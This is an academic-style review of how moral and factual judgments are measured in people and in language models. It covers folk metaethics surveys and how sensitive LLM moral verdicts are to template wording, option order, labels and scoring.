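When a template ends in "from 0 to 100", a respondent who gives 95 to the wrongness of murder and 60 to the wrongness of queue-jumping may be reporting how bad the two things are, rather than how certain they are that each is wrong. Respondents could read the scale this way even if moral realism is correct, but they can't do the same with claims about latitude.

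Some comparisons make sense on all three views. If a respondent affirms that stealing is wrong but denies that lying is, they judge the two differently, whether their judgments are beliefs or attitudes. Two respondents who answer the same moral question differently also differ in their judgments on any of these views. Researchers can also compare how often people contradict themselves about morals and about facts, since someone who affirms both that stealing is wrong and that it isn't has made a mistake on all three views (though expressivists have more difficulty explaining why). However, researchers can't assume that a lower average on a confidence scale shows that people hold moral claims less firmly than factual ones. If expressivists are right, the two averages may not be amounts of the same thing, and measurement invariance would then fail regardless of what data researchers collect.

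### "True" is not uniform among facts either

In *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, Reuter and Brun found that people vary substantially in how they use "true" even for ordinary empirical statements. They conclude that the word is ambiguous between fitting the facts and fitting with other things one accepts. According to Ricciardi and Reuter's *Truth and Perspective*, a substantial number of English speakers in several studies counted a statement as true when the speaker had good reason for it, even if it didn't match the facts.

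In *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues (2026) separate three decisions that a question about truth can involve: whether a statement is the sort of thing that can be true, whether it is true, and whether to assert it. They describe an experiment in which people who knew exactly how accurate a statement was still judged it true or false depending on whether its source was trying to inform or deceive. Only the second decision is likely to be difficult for a claim about latitude, but all three might be for a claim about abortion, and a researcher can't tell from a single "no" which decision produced it. Oktar and colleagues add that language models probably don't evaluate truth by the same mechanisms as people, but could learn to mimic people's habits from training on human text and ratings.

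### The same questions about four kinds of statement

Goodwin and Darley studied how ordinary people judge moral and factual statements. In their first experiment, students marked each statement as true, false or "an opinion or attitude". In the second, 76 new participants saw nearly the same statements and said whether there could be a correct answer as to whether each was true. Both groups then judged five disagreements, saying whether the other person was "surely mistaken" or whether possibly neither side was mistaken.

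Goodwin and Darley combined each student's two answers into a score from 1 to 3. Students scored 3 if they called the claim true and said the person who disagreed was surely mistaken. They scored 1 if they called it an opinion and said that nobody had to be mistaken, and 2 if their answers were mixed.

| | Fact | Ethics | Convention | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called "an opinion or attitude" (first experiment) | 10% | 62% | 44% | 91% |
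| Said to have no correct answer (second experiment) | 11% | 47% | 36% | 83% |
| Objectivity score (first experiment) | 2.91 | 2.56 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Objectivity score (second experiment) | 2.70 | 2.60 | 1.97 | 1.43 |

The well-known conclusion that people treat ethics as almost as objective as science comes from the scores. In the second experiment, the difference between facts and ethics was not statistically significant. But in the percentages in the top half of the table, ethics ranks below convention. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the choice of statements. The percentages cover the full list, which included abortion, euthanasia and stem cell research under ethics and two traffic rules under convention. Most students thought it simply true that driving through a red light is wrong. The scores cover only five statements per student, which Goodwin and Darley chose because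 they were typical of their category and the student felt strongly about them. None of these was a traffic rule.

Responses also varied widely between ethical statements. In the first experiment, 68% of students called it true that opening fire on a crowd is bad, but only 2% called it true that early abortion is permissible, although on average they agreed with both statements. Only 13 of the 50 students gave all the ethical statements the same status. An average for "ethics" therefore depends heavily on how many contested issues the researcher includes.

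Changing the question also changed the answers, more so for ethics than for facts. Replacing "opinion" with "no correct answer" lowered the figure for ethics from 62% to 47% but left the figure for facts at about one in ten. The gap between the two domains shrank from 52 percentage points to 36. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and the lists were not quite identical, but the pattern is consistent with a template-by-domain interaction in people.

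### What the participants thought they were answering

Goodwin and Darley changed the question because they worried that students were using "true" and "opinion" to express how sure they were. Agreement with one statement of taste averaged 5.52 out of 6, yet 88% of students called it an opinion, which is some evidence that they could distinguish strong agreement from objectivity. But among the ethical statements, agreement and objectivity were correlated at 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. One would have expected the correlation to fall if the new question had stopped students from confusing objectivity with confidence.

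The remaining question may be partly responsible. Beebe (2015), in *The Empirical Study of Folk Metaethics*, notes that "surely mistaken" most naturally conveys confidence in one's own opinion. Even if "surely" is dropped, a person who thinks robbery is wrong can work out that someone who denies it is mistaken without considering what makes moral claims true. Beebe also doubts that "opinion" is a good opposite of "true", since people's opinions about who will run for president, for example, are true or false. In everyday speech, "just an opinion" often means that somebody lacks good evidence. If the students read it that way, they were grading the evidence for each claim.

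Beebe and others adopted a simpler question. They had participants imagine that another person disputed a claim, and asked whether both sides could be right or whether somebody had to be wrong. This wording mentions neither opinions nor being sure. But the answers about physical facts were very odd. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, collect the share of Americans who said that both people could be correct:

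| Claim in dispute | Both could be correct |
|---|---|
| Exercise helps people lose weight | 75% |
| Humans are the main cause of global warming | 61% |
| Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday | 45% |
| The number of stars in the universe is even | 44% |
| New York is further north than Los Angeles | 8% |

In China, Poland and Ecuador, around half of participants gave the same answer about Caesar's wine. Plausibly, they took the question to be whether *either* person might be right, for all anyone knows, since it is very unlikely that so many people think there are no definite facts about the past. Bush and Moss cite a study of children that supports this interpretation. When nine-year-olds said that two people could both be right about why a dog had left its food, 66% of their explanations were about uncertainty. One child said that there was "no way to know for sure".

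A study that used only the statement about New York as its factual control would have concluded that people treat facts as objective and euthanasia as relative. The wider set of facts suggests that the question partly measures how settled an issue seems. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (Beebe and Sackris, 2016) reports that people attributed almost as much objectivity to ethical statements as to physical facts. This doesn't clearly show that people treat the two alike, because contested and unknowable facts probably lowered the average for physical facts.

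There is some evidence on the other side. Beebe describes a study in which Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked participants whether both people in a moral disagreement could be correct and, separately, whether both had good reasons for their beliefs. Participants answered the two questions differently, so they did not treat them as the same. Beebe notes that the perceived strength of the reasons could still have influenced their answers.

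People may also respond to how many others agree. In later work, Goodwin and Darley found that participants rated a moral view as more objective when told that more people shared it. Some philosophers consider this sensible, because wide agreement is some evidence that there is a fact to agree about. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, suggest instead that people use their answers about objectivity to show how much disagreement they will tolerate. Their participants saw relativists as more tolerant and empathic than objectivists, and objectivists as more morally serious. When asked to answer in the way that would impress somebody, participants changed their answers according to whether that person agreed with them. But merely telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect, so it is unclear how much people signal without being asked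 to.

The most direct way to find out how people understand a question is to ask them. Goodwin and Darley had students explain why the other person might disagree, and discarded 7 of 102 responses because the student had imagined something other than a moral disagreement. Bush and Moss reexamined these explanations and judged that 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral attitudes, 44% did not, and the rest were unclear. One student supposed that anyone who defended the bank robbery must have had extreme circumstances in mind. Bush and Moss's figures come from a single coder, and the gap between 7% and 44% shows how much the result depends on the coder's strictness. Even by the lenient count, many explanations would fit either reading.

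People seem to understand the technical term "objective" even less well. Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective. After the two coders discussed the answers, one found three that matched the philosophers' meaning and the other found none. About 40% of respondents described something close to the opposite, for example that everyone has their own view of what is moral.

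### Better questions and what they found

Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, tried to fix the method. They first explained the difference between making a moral judgment and making a claim about the nature of morality, and tested whether participants had understood it. Participants decided for themselves which of ten statements were moral. They then chose among answers corresponding to six positions, including the views that moral facts depend on one's culture and that they depend on the individual. When two people from the same culture disagree, both a cultural relativist and a realist would say that somebody is wrong, so the researchers repeated each disagreement with the two people belonging to different cultures to distinguish the two positions.

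The results were nearly the opposite of the earlier conclusion. Participants rejected objective moral truth in 77% of responses to general questions about morality and almost 90% of responses about particular issues. Yet about three-quarters of responses treated moral sentences as capable of being true or false. Most participants apparently thought that moral claims can be true, but that a person's own beliefs or culture make them true. If so, they took "Is it true that stealing is wrong?" to be partly a question about people's opinions, a reading that realists and expressivists would both reject.

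Part of the change came from the scoring. Pölzler and Wright rescored their own data in the old way, which counted as a realist anyone who said that one of two disagreeing people from the same culture must be wrong. The share of realist answers about particular issues rose from 11% to 40%, so more than a quarter of the responses were reclassified only because the researchers interpreted them differently.

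The repaired method also has weaknesses. It offered four answers that reject objective truth and only two that accept it, so careless choices could inflate the number of people who seem to reject it. The researchers excluded 55 of 172 participants, and those who remained had received a short lesson in metaethics. Bush and Moss object that a study that gives such training measures what people would think after some philosophy instead of what they think now. Pölzler and Wright reply that people may have no definite view until they have reflected. In a separate study, they checked the disagreement questions on other subjects and found that people mostly treated scientific statements as objective, but not conventions or preferences.

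They had less success with "true" itself. In a pilot study, they tried to find out whether people understood moral truth as a match with the facts or as something else, but the participants' explanations showed that they had seriously misunderstood the questions. In the final version, they simply encouraged all participants to think of truth as a match with the facts.

The available answers affect the results even in a much simpler survey. In a telephone poll that Beebe describes, people could say that neither side of a moral disagreement was true or false. This became the most common alternative to saying that one side was right, although the simpler question used earlier had not offered it. *Folk moral objectivism and its measurement* (2019) gives another reason not to rely on one question. Its questionnaire divides belief in moral objectivity into three dimensions, and a single score would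 combine two that were related to punitiveness in opposite directions. People who saw moral truth as universal were more inclined to punish norm-breakers, while people who saw it as independent were less inclined to do so.

Beebe advises asking several questions about each claim, including how strongly the person holds it, what reasons there are on each side, and whether any circumstances would change the verdict. One of the proposed questions is whether there is a single correct answer, even if nobody is completely sure of it. This would suit a shared template well because it separates whether a correct answer exists from whether anyone knows it, so someone who is unsure about Caesar's wine can still say yes.

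### A template for moral conviction

Linda Skitka and other social psychologists have used a template that avoids the word "true". Respondents rate how far their attitude on a given issue reflects their core moral beliefs and convictions. Letting respondents decide which issues are moral is an advantage because, as Beebe notes, people disagree about whether abortion and anonymous donations to charity are moral issues.

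*Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Bauman and Sargis, 2005) found that moral conviction predicted how much social and physical distance people wanted from someone who disagreed with them, even after controlling for attitude strength. This suggests that moral conviction is not just another name for a strong attitude. Groups whose members disagreed on an issue they saw as moral also showed less goodwill and had more difficulty agreeing on a procedure for resolving the dispute.

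Across many issues, the sentence measures something that a strong attitude alone doesn't account for, which is the kind of discriminant validity a confidence template would need. But it won't work for every topic. People have no attitude toward the latitude of Boston that could reflect their moral convictions, so a low rating there would mean little. A high rating also doesn't show that the respondent regards a moral claim as objectively true. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* (Pölzler and Wright, 2019) reports that people who give objectivist answers also tend to be less tolerant of those who disagree with them, but this shared correlate doesn't show that the two measures capture the same thing.

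### "Wrong", "permissible" and "should"

Moral words are not interchangeable either. People can agree that giving anonymously to charity is good and that not doing so is usually permissible, but disagree about whether a particular person should give. "Should it be allowed?" is also a different question, because someone can think an act is wrong and still not want to forbid it.

The choice of word may have affected Goodwin and Darley's results. The ethical statements that students most often regarded as a matter of truth called an act wrong or bad. The statements about abortion, euthanasia and stem cell research, which hardly any students regarded this way, were about what is permissible. Pölzler and Wright confirm in their review that negative moral statements draw more objectivist answers than positive ones. The word can't be the whole explanation, because Beebe and colleagues later used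 the statement that stem cell research is morally *wrong*, and it still drew few objectivist answers.

When experiments keep the act the same and change only the word, people's judgments differ, but mostly modestly. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, gave people 15 short stories and asked whether the act in each was wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy. People were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. Half of the participants saw "morally" before the adjective, and they judged disgusting acts more leniently than the other half, presumably because people who didn't see "morally" also counted their distaste. The effects were small, so the researchers concluded that studies with different wordings are comparable.

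Two words can get similar average ratings even when they depend on different things. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), Fiery Cushman varied what a person in a story intended, believed and caused. Judgments of whether the act was wrong or permissible depended mainly on what the person intended and believed, while judgments of blame and punishment also depended heavily on whether harm resulted. In *It's not right but it's permitted* (2017), Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal told some participants that the act in a dilemma was legal and others that it was illegal. This affected judgments for all seven terms they tested, but permissibility most. A template that uses "permissible" therefore partly measures people's beliefs about the law.

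## How much do answers depend on the wording of the template?

People's judgments shift slightly when a researcher replaces "wrong" with "forbidden", which is reasonable because the two words differ in meaning. Language models also change their answers even when the meaning stays the same, for example when "no" comes before "yes" in a list of options. How often this happens depends on which part of the prompt changes.

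To see the parts, take the item "Is it wrong to keep a wallet you found? Answer with one letter. (A) Yes (B) No" and alter it in four ways:

| What changes | Reworded item |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Would keeping a wallet you found be wrong? Answer with one letter. (A) Yes (B) No |
| Option labels and order | Is it wrong to keep a wallet you found? Answer with one number. (1) No (2) Yes |
| Answer format | Is it wrong to keep a wallet you found? Answer in your own words. |
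| Order of verdict and explanation | Is it wrong to keep a wallet you found? Explain your reasoning, then answer with one letter. (A) Yes (B) No |

Someone who thinks it is wrong to keep a lost wallet should say so however the question is worded. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, treats answers that change with the wording as a failure of reliability. It cites a study in which small changes to the prompt altered how often a model chose one moral category by as much as 164%.

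A model that responds to a change in the question itself has not failed in this way. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), 12 models could choose either side of a dilemma, a compromise or a way of reframing the problem. Every model chose the last two options more often when the prompt emphasized resolving the conflict than when the prompt was neutral. That emphasis set a different standard, so the prompt was a different question rather than a paraphrase of the neutral one.

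### Early evidence from templates for social bias

Researchers measuring gender stereotypes encountered this sensitivity to wording before those measuring moral judgments. Their templates have a slot for a person, as in "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]", and they compare a model's scores when "my son" or "my daughter" fills it. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took templates from earlier studies, changed the tense, voice, punctuation or a few words, and measured the bias again. The change in measured bias ranged from −81% to +162%, depending on the task. In one task, 13 of 40 reworded templates led to a different conclusion about whether the model favored men, women or neither.

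The largest change came from the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]". With this wording, the model RoBERTa associated 21% of negative traits more strongly with male words than with female ones. Replacing "is" with "was" raised the figure to 71%, and replacing it with "can be described as" lowered it to 3%. The average over four rewordings was 55%, a 162% increase over the original 21%.

*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam et al., 2022) reports the same fragility in two widely used bias benchmarks. One benchmark pairs sentences such as "The doctor bought a bagel" and "The man bought a bagel", and checks whether a model wrongly infers one from the other. Negating both verbs should have no bearing on stereotypes about doctors, but it cut one model's bias score from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank relative to another model.

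Although these results concern bias, they are relevant to moral-factual comparisons because a bias score, like a moral-factual gap, is a difference between two sets of items that share a template. The measured bias changed because the rewordings shifted the scores for men and women by different amounts, which is the equivalent of a template-by-domain interaction. However, the models were small by current standards, and both extreme figures come from only three or four rewordings. Seshadri and colleagues also did not require the rewordings to be exactly equivalent, and "was" arguably means something different from "is".

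### MoralChoice and its six question forms

The MoralChoice survey in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) varies wording by design. It contains 687 scenarios with an obvious answer, such as whether to wait for a pedestrian, and 680 without one, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. Each scenario offers two actions.

The researchers used three templates. The first asked which action the model would take and told it to answer "A" or "B". The second told it to repeat the chosen action word for word. The third asked for a yes or no answer on whether it preferred one action over the other. Presenting the two actions in both orders gave six question forms. Each of the 28 models answered every form five or ten times, so the researchers could estimate how likely it was to choose each action.

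They then calculated two separate measures. The first is how uncertain the model is within a single form, measured by entropy:

uncertainty = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each action. With two actions, this is 0 if the model always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half of the time. The researchers averaged it over the six forms. The second measure is how consistent the model is across forms:

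consistency = 1 − average over forms of Σ p log₂ (p / p̄)

where p̄ is the action's average probability over all forms. Consistency is 1 when every form gives the same probabilities. Two invented models show why both measures are useful:

| | Probability of the first action in each form | Average | Uncertainty within a form | Consistency across forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
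| Model Q | 0.5 in all six | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Model P gives a firm answer each time, but the answer depends on the question form, while model Q is undecided under every form. Judged by the average alone, both would look undecided. Scherrer and colleagues found both patterns among small models that did poorly on the obvious scenarios. Three from OpenAI were certain but inconsistent, like P, and several from Google and the BigScience project were consistent but uncertain, like Q. Larger models mostly chose the sensible action in these scenarios.

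Scherrer and colleagues gave the templates equal weight and acknowledge that different weights could lead to different conclusions. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of the question, they recorded a probability of 0.5, which makes refusal look like indecision. The templates also may not be fully equivalent, since a person can prefer one action and admit that they would take the other.

### Changing the labels and order of options

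A replication of a study by Takemoto shows how much the choice of labels can distort results when a researcher uses only one set. In the original study, Takemoto gave language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and someone will die whether or not it swerves. The models chose between "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto concluded that most of them shared some human preferences, such as saving people over pets.

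Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with one of the same models, Llama 2 7B, and got nearly identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's valid answers were "(B)", and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always answers "(B)" can appear to have preferences because Takemoto's program distributed the victims unevenly between the two options. In dilemmas that set people against pets, the first option spared the pets about 6,300 times and the people about 2,000 times. A model that always chose the first option would therefore appear to prefer pets, and one that always chose the second would appear to prefer people.

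Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested four open models on 16 versions of the prompt. The versions differed in labels, order, separators and minor details of wording, such as whether "Respond with one word only" was rephrased as a question.

| Model | Answers changed, "Case 1/2" labels | Answers changed, "(A)/(B)" labels | Dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
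| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

The first two columns give the average share of answers that differed from those to the original prompt. Some of these differences are random, because the researchers used a setting at which a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Still, the smaller models often changed close to half of their answers, which is about what random guessing would produce.

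Mistral 7B changed only 10% of its choices when the two labels switched places and the dilemmas stayed put, but 78% when the dilemmas switched places. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for one label. A preference for one position fits these results better, because a model that followed the label would have changed its choice when the labels moved.

Another test replaced the dilemmas with a choice between killing pedestrians and sparing everyone, to check whether the models had simply failed to understand the task. The models were highly accurate across the different prompts. The labels and layout mattered mainly when the model had no clear reason to choose either option.

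### Changing the story, the instructions and the place of the explanation

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured random variation directly, which makes other changes easier to interpret. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or declined to give a verdict.

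Some changes were to the story, which corresponds to the topic term in a template, and others were to the surrounding instructions, which correspond to the template itself.

| Change | Part of the prompt | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| None (three identical runs) | — | 8.3% |
| Removing a sentence, or adding or altering an irrelevant detail | Story | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story in neutral first or third person | Story | 24.3% |
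| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | Template | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation | Template | 22.5% |
| Giving the story with no instructions | Template | 55.0% |

The small edits changed no more verdicts than running the same prompt again. Retelling the story had a much larger effect, but it is debatable whether a model should ignore that change. A narrator who asks "Am I the asshole?" is a party to the dispute, and a reader might reasonably judge their account differently from a neutral report.

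The effects of changing the template are harder to justify. Moving the same instructions to another part of the prompt adds no information about who was at fault, but it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. The comparison between the two groups of changes is not quite fair, because the researchers tested the template changes on a sample with equal numbers of each of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts were by far the most stable. The template changes would therefore probably alter a smaller share of verdicts on the full collection.

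The order of verdict and explanation can matter because a model that gives its verdict first cannot draw on an explanation it has not yet written. Asking for the explanation first changed almost a quarter of verdicts. However, the share of all verdicts that blamed exactly one side fell only from 71.0% to 67.2%, so many of the changes must have offset each other.

Removing the instructions cut the share of responses that blamed the narrator from 38.2% to 9.2%. Without them, 21% of responses to unedited stories contained no verdict, because the models mostly offered support and practical advice. Part of the 55% comes from the difficulty of sorting free-form advice into five categories. Two human annotators chose the same category only 66.1% of the time. They agreed 88.7% of the time on whether a response blamed the narrator, so sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain the drop in blame.

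In personality tests, Schwager and colleagues also found that rewording a test item matters less than changing the rest of the prompt. They combined five versions each of the instructions, the item, the description of the person to imitate and the answer symbols, which makes 625 prompts per item for each person. On average, two equivalent prompts gave answers about half a point to one point apart on the five-point scale. In most of the 13 models, new instructions or new symbols (A to E instead of 1 to 5, for example) moved the answers further than rewording the item, such as changing "Is talkative" to "Has a lot to say".

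The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so these figures may not apply to larger ones. Small shifts in the answers can also reflect a failure to process parts of the prompt. Schwager and colleagues conclude that this happened with some of the smallest models, which barely reacted to certain parts.

### Separating a judgment from a preference for "yes" or "no"

In a large study of moral decisions, Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that models often give the same answer when asked if they approve of something as when asked if they oppose it. A model that answers "no" to both has expressed no clear judgment. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) presents a way to separate the judgment from the other influences on such answers.

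The method uses pairs of prompts that differ in one factor that should be irrelevant. For example, one prompt ends "Do you APPROVE" of the act and the other "Do you OPPOSE" it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the act when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability that it endorses the act when "no" is the endorsing answer. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

A model that always endorses the act has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so its stance is 1 and its pull is 0. A model that answers "no" to every question has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its pull is −1, the strongest possible pull toward "no". If p₊ is 0.5 and p₋ is 0.9, the stance is 0.4 and the pull is −0.4. A researcher who asked only the first question would think this model undecided, and one who asked only the second would think it strongly in favor.

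Huang also varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, because reversing the question does not show whether the model favors the word "no" or its position. With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 when it did not reason before answering. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. With "no" first, the two preferences opposed each other, and the pull was about −0.49.

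Another set of prompts replaced the words "yes" and "no" with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no, and then swapped the letters. This revealed a preference for affirming whatever the question proposed, regardless of the word, letter or position. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased in the yes-or-no test, with a pull of −0.08, but its preference for affirming was +0.42 when the question was reversed by changing only the verb. When Huang replaced the whole question instead, the preference shrank to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

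Huang collected 1.35 million answers from ten recent models in 23 configurations. Every configuration had at least one pull whose 95% interval excluded zero. With so many intervals, some would exclude zero by chance, but the largest pulls are far too large to be due to chance. But the main comparison uses only 18 dilemmas, and collecting more answers to them would not show whether the results hold for other dilemmas.

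Reasoning before answering reduced some of these problems. It brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's pull 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, it almost eliminated the preference for a position but not the preference for a word. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models designed to reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the template changed.

Many researchers now routinely vary the order of options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which had a model choose between two moral violations at a time, showed every pair in both orders and calls this standard practice. It also notes that order and wording affect human moral judgments, and that researchers have not settled whether the effects are larger in models.

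### Could the problem be in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that models are less sensitive to wording than many studies suggest. They tested seven models with 12 templates on six benchmarks that have correct answers. They scored the answers conventionally, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options or searching the response for an expected string, and also by having another language model judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

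How much results varied across templates depended heavily on the scoring method. With conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between templates' rankings of four open models also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92. Human annotators largely agreed with the judging model.

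This explains well the cases where the model's answer stays the same but the scoring program fails to recognize it. For example, a template might ask for a number when the program looks for a letter, or a model might write "the second option" when the program expects "B". Such errors can make a change of format, labels or wording look like a change in the model's answer. The criticism also applies to Schwager and colleagues, who read the probabilities of answer symbols. Two of the larger Qwen models put less than 2.2% of their probability on anything other than a permitted answer, and their answers still moved considerably. This is only a partial defense, because the first symbol a model favors can differ from the answer it would write out.

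Better scoring would not remove changes from one valid answer to another, such as those caused by a preference for the first option or by writing the explanation before the answer. Oh and Demberg discarded invalid responses, so every change they counted was a switch between two dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise asked for a named verdict in a fixed format, except when they gave no instructions.

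Even on questions with correct answers, a model's average score can stay stable while its individual answers change. In the human-scored sample from Hua and colleagues, 73% of questions received the same mark under all 12 templates. For a benchmark of very difficult science questions, the figure was only 52%. The model's overall score barely moved, although many answers switched between right and wrong.

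Hua and colleagues' method also needs a correct answer for the judge to compare with, which most moral questions lack. Huang avoided this problem by having models state in their own words what they would do and using other models only to record the decision. Two families of judging models agreed on 99.3% of the responses. For a typical configuration, the decisions correlated at 0.87 with the model's ratings of the same acts on numerical scales. This supports a version of Hua and colleagues' argument for moral questions, because much of the inconsistency disappeared once models no longer had to answer in a code such as "yes" or "A".

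But instructions still influence answers when the format is open. Huang told models that they had to decide, and 97.5% of the responses contained a clear decision. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only a story, about a fifth of the responses had no verdict. The dilemmas were different, but the instruction to decide probably explains part of the gap.

### When wording sensitivity biases the moral-factual gap

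A comparison of moral and factual judgments can be accurate even when individual answers depend heavily on the template's wording. A different template can change many answers but leave the averages about the same, as mostly happened when van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation first. If the averages do change, the gap between the two domains is biased only if the template affects them differently (a template-by-domain interaction).

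The most direct evidence comes from *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, in which Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared exam questions with surveys of opinions and values. They applied seven kinds of change to three collections of each type and tested models from four families. They defined consistency as the share of a question's versions on which a model gave its most common answer.

| What changes | Exam questions | Opinions and values | Difference |
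|---|---|---|---|
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.157 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.130 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.057 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.050 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 | 0.021 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.015 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.005 |

Models were less consistent about opinions than about exam questions, but the size of the difference depended strongly on the kind of change made to the template. The difference almost vanished for synonyms, so a researcher who tested only synonyms would conclude that the template worked about equally well for both kinds of question and would miss the effects of layout and order.

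The figures for option order call for some caution. A consistency of 0.485 is surprisingly low for exam questions, since a model that knows the answer should find it in a new position. Kamal and colleagues say they tracked the correct answer when they shuffled the options. Survey questions have no correct answer to track, so some of the difference in that row may come from scoring. Survey scales also have neighboring options such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and a small shift between them counts as a complete change. The surveys also covered politics and general values, and few of their questions resemble "Is stealing wrong?".

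Lower consistency also doesn't reveal in which direction the average moved, if it moved at all. For that, it helps to know which items are easiest to influence. Huang found that the pulls were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, and vanished where it had a firm view. The following formula describes the pattern:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here p is the probability of a given answer, θ is the model's stance on a scale from −1 to 1, m is how strongly the irrelevant factor affects the answer, and s is how gradually the model's answers change as its stance changes. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result into a probability.

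In an invented example, a model slightly favors whichever option comes first, with m = 0.15 and s = 0.3. It leans firmly toward "yes" on a set of factual claims (θ = 0.75) and is evenly divided on a set of moral claims (θ = 0).

| | Probability of "yes", factual claims | Probability of "yes", moral claims | Gap (moral minus factual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" first | 0.95 | 0.62 | −0.33 |
| "No" first | 0.88 | 0.38 | −0.50 |
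| Average of both orders | 0.92 | 0.50 | −0.42 |
| No preference for either position | 0.92 | 0.50 | −0.42 |

The model's preference for the first option is equally strong in both domains, but it changes the moral scores by 0.24 and the factual scores by only 0.07, because the factual answers are already close to certain and can't shift much. Using only the first order would therefore underestimate the gap between the domains, and using only the second would overestimate it. Averaging the two orders gives almost exactly the gap that a model with no such preference would show.

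How much the scores change with the template's wording depends on how settled each question is for the model, not on whether it is about morality. If the factual claims were about unsolved historical puzzles and the moral claims were about running over pedestrians, the factual scores would be the ones that changed.

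## What else changes when only the topic term is replaced?

Suppose a researcher takes the template "How confident are you that {claim}?" and replaces "Boston is further north than Los Angeles" with "euthanasia is permissible". The subject changes from geography to ethics, and several other things change too. People can check the claim about Boston in an atlas, but they disagree about euthanasia. Euthanasia is also a more upsetting subject, and developers may have trained the model to be careful with it. If the two scores differ, any of these changes could be the reason.

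Replacing the topic term can change the model's confidence itself. The gap between moral and factual scores then reflects a real difference in confidence, but morality may not be the cause. The new term can also raise or lower every score regardless of confidence (the intercept), make scores respond more or less strongly to confidence (the loading), or make them measure something other than confidence (the construct).

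| What changes with the topic | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an agreed answer exists | Boston's latitude; euthanasia | True confidence |
| Familiarity from training text | "Stealing is wrong"; the depth of an obscure lake | True confidence, and the intercept if familiar wording alone raises the score |
| Fit with the template | "How harmful is …?" asked about arson and about a prime number | Construct |
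| Meaning of the answer words | "Wrong" applied to a theft and to a sum | Construct |
| Emotional charge | Cruelty to children; river sediment | Intercept |
| Trained caution | Abortion; photosynthesis | Intercept or loading, and no score at all if the model refuses |

The last column is partly inference, because most available studies measured how much scores changed but did not estimate intercepts and loadings.

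### Agreed answers and fitting questions

A model that represents people's disagreement about euthanasia should be less confident about it, and a good template should measure that lower confidence. The difference isn't necessarily due entirely to the topic being moral, since an unsolved factual question might score just as low.

Pairing contested moral claims with unsolved factual ones may not match them completely. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models hold back when a question has no definite answer, and separated questions whose answer nobody knows from those whose answer depends on a personal viewpoint. The models generally recognized unknown answers but often gave definite replies to the other kinds of question. Newer models may do better. Still, a model may treat questions nobody can answer differently from questions people disagree about,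 even though neither has an agreed answer.

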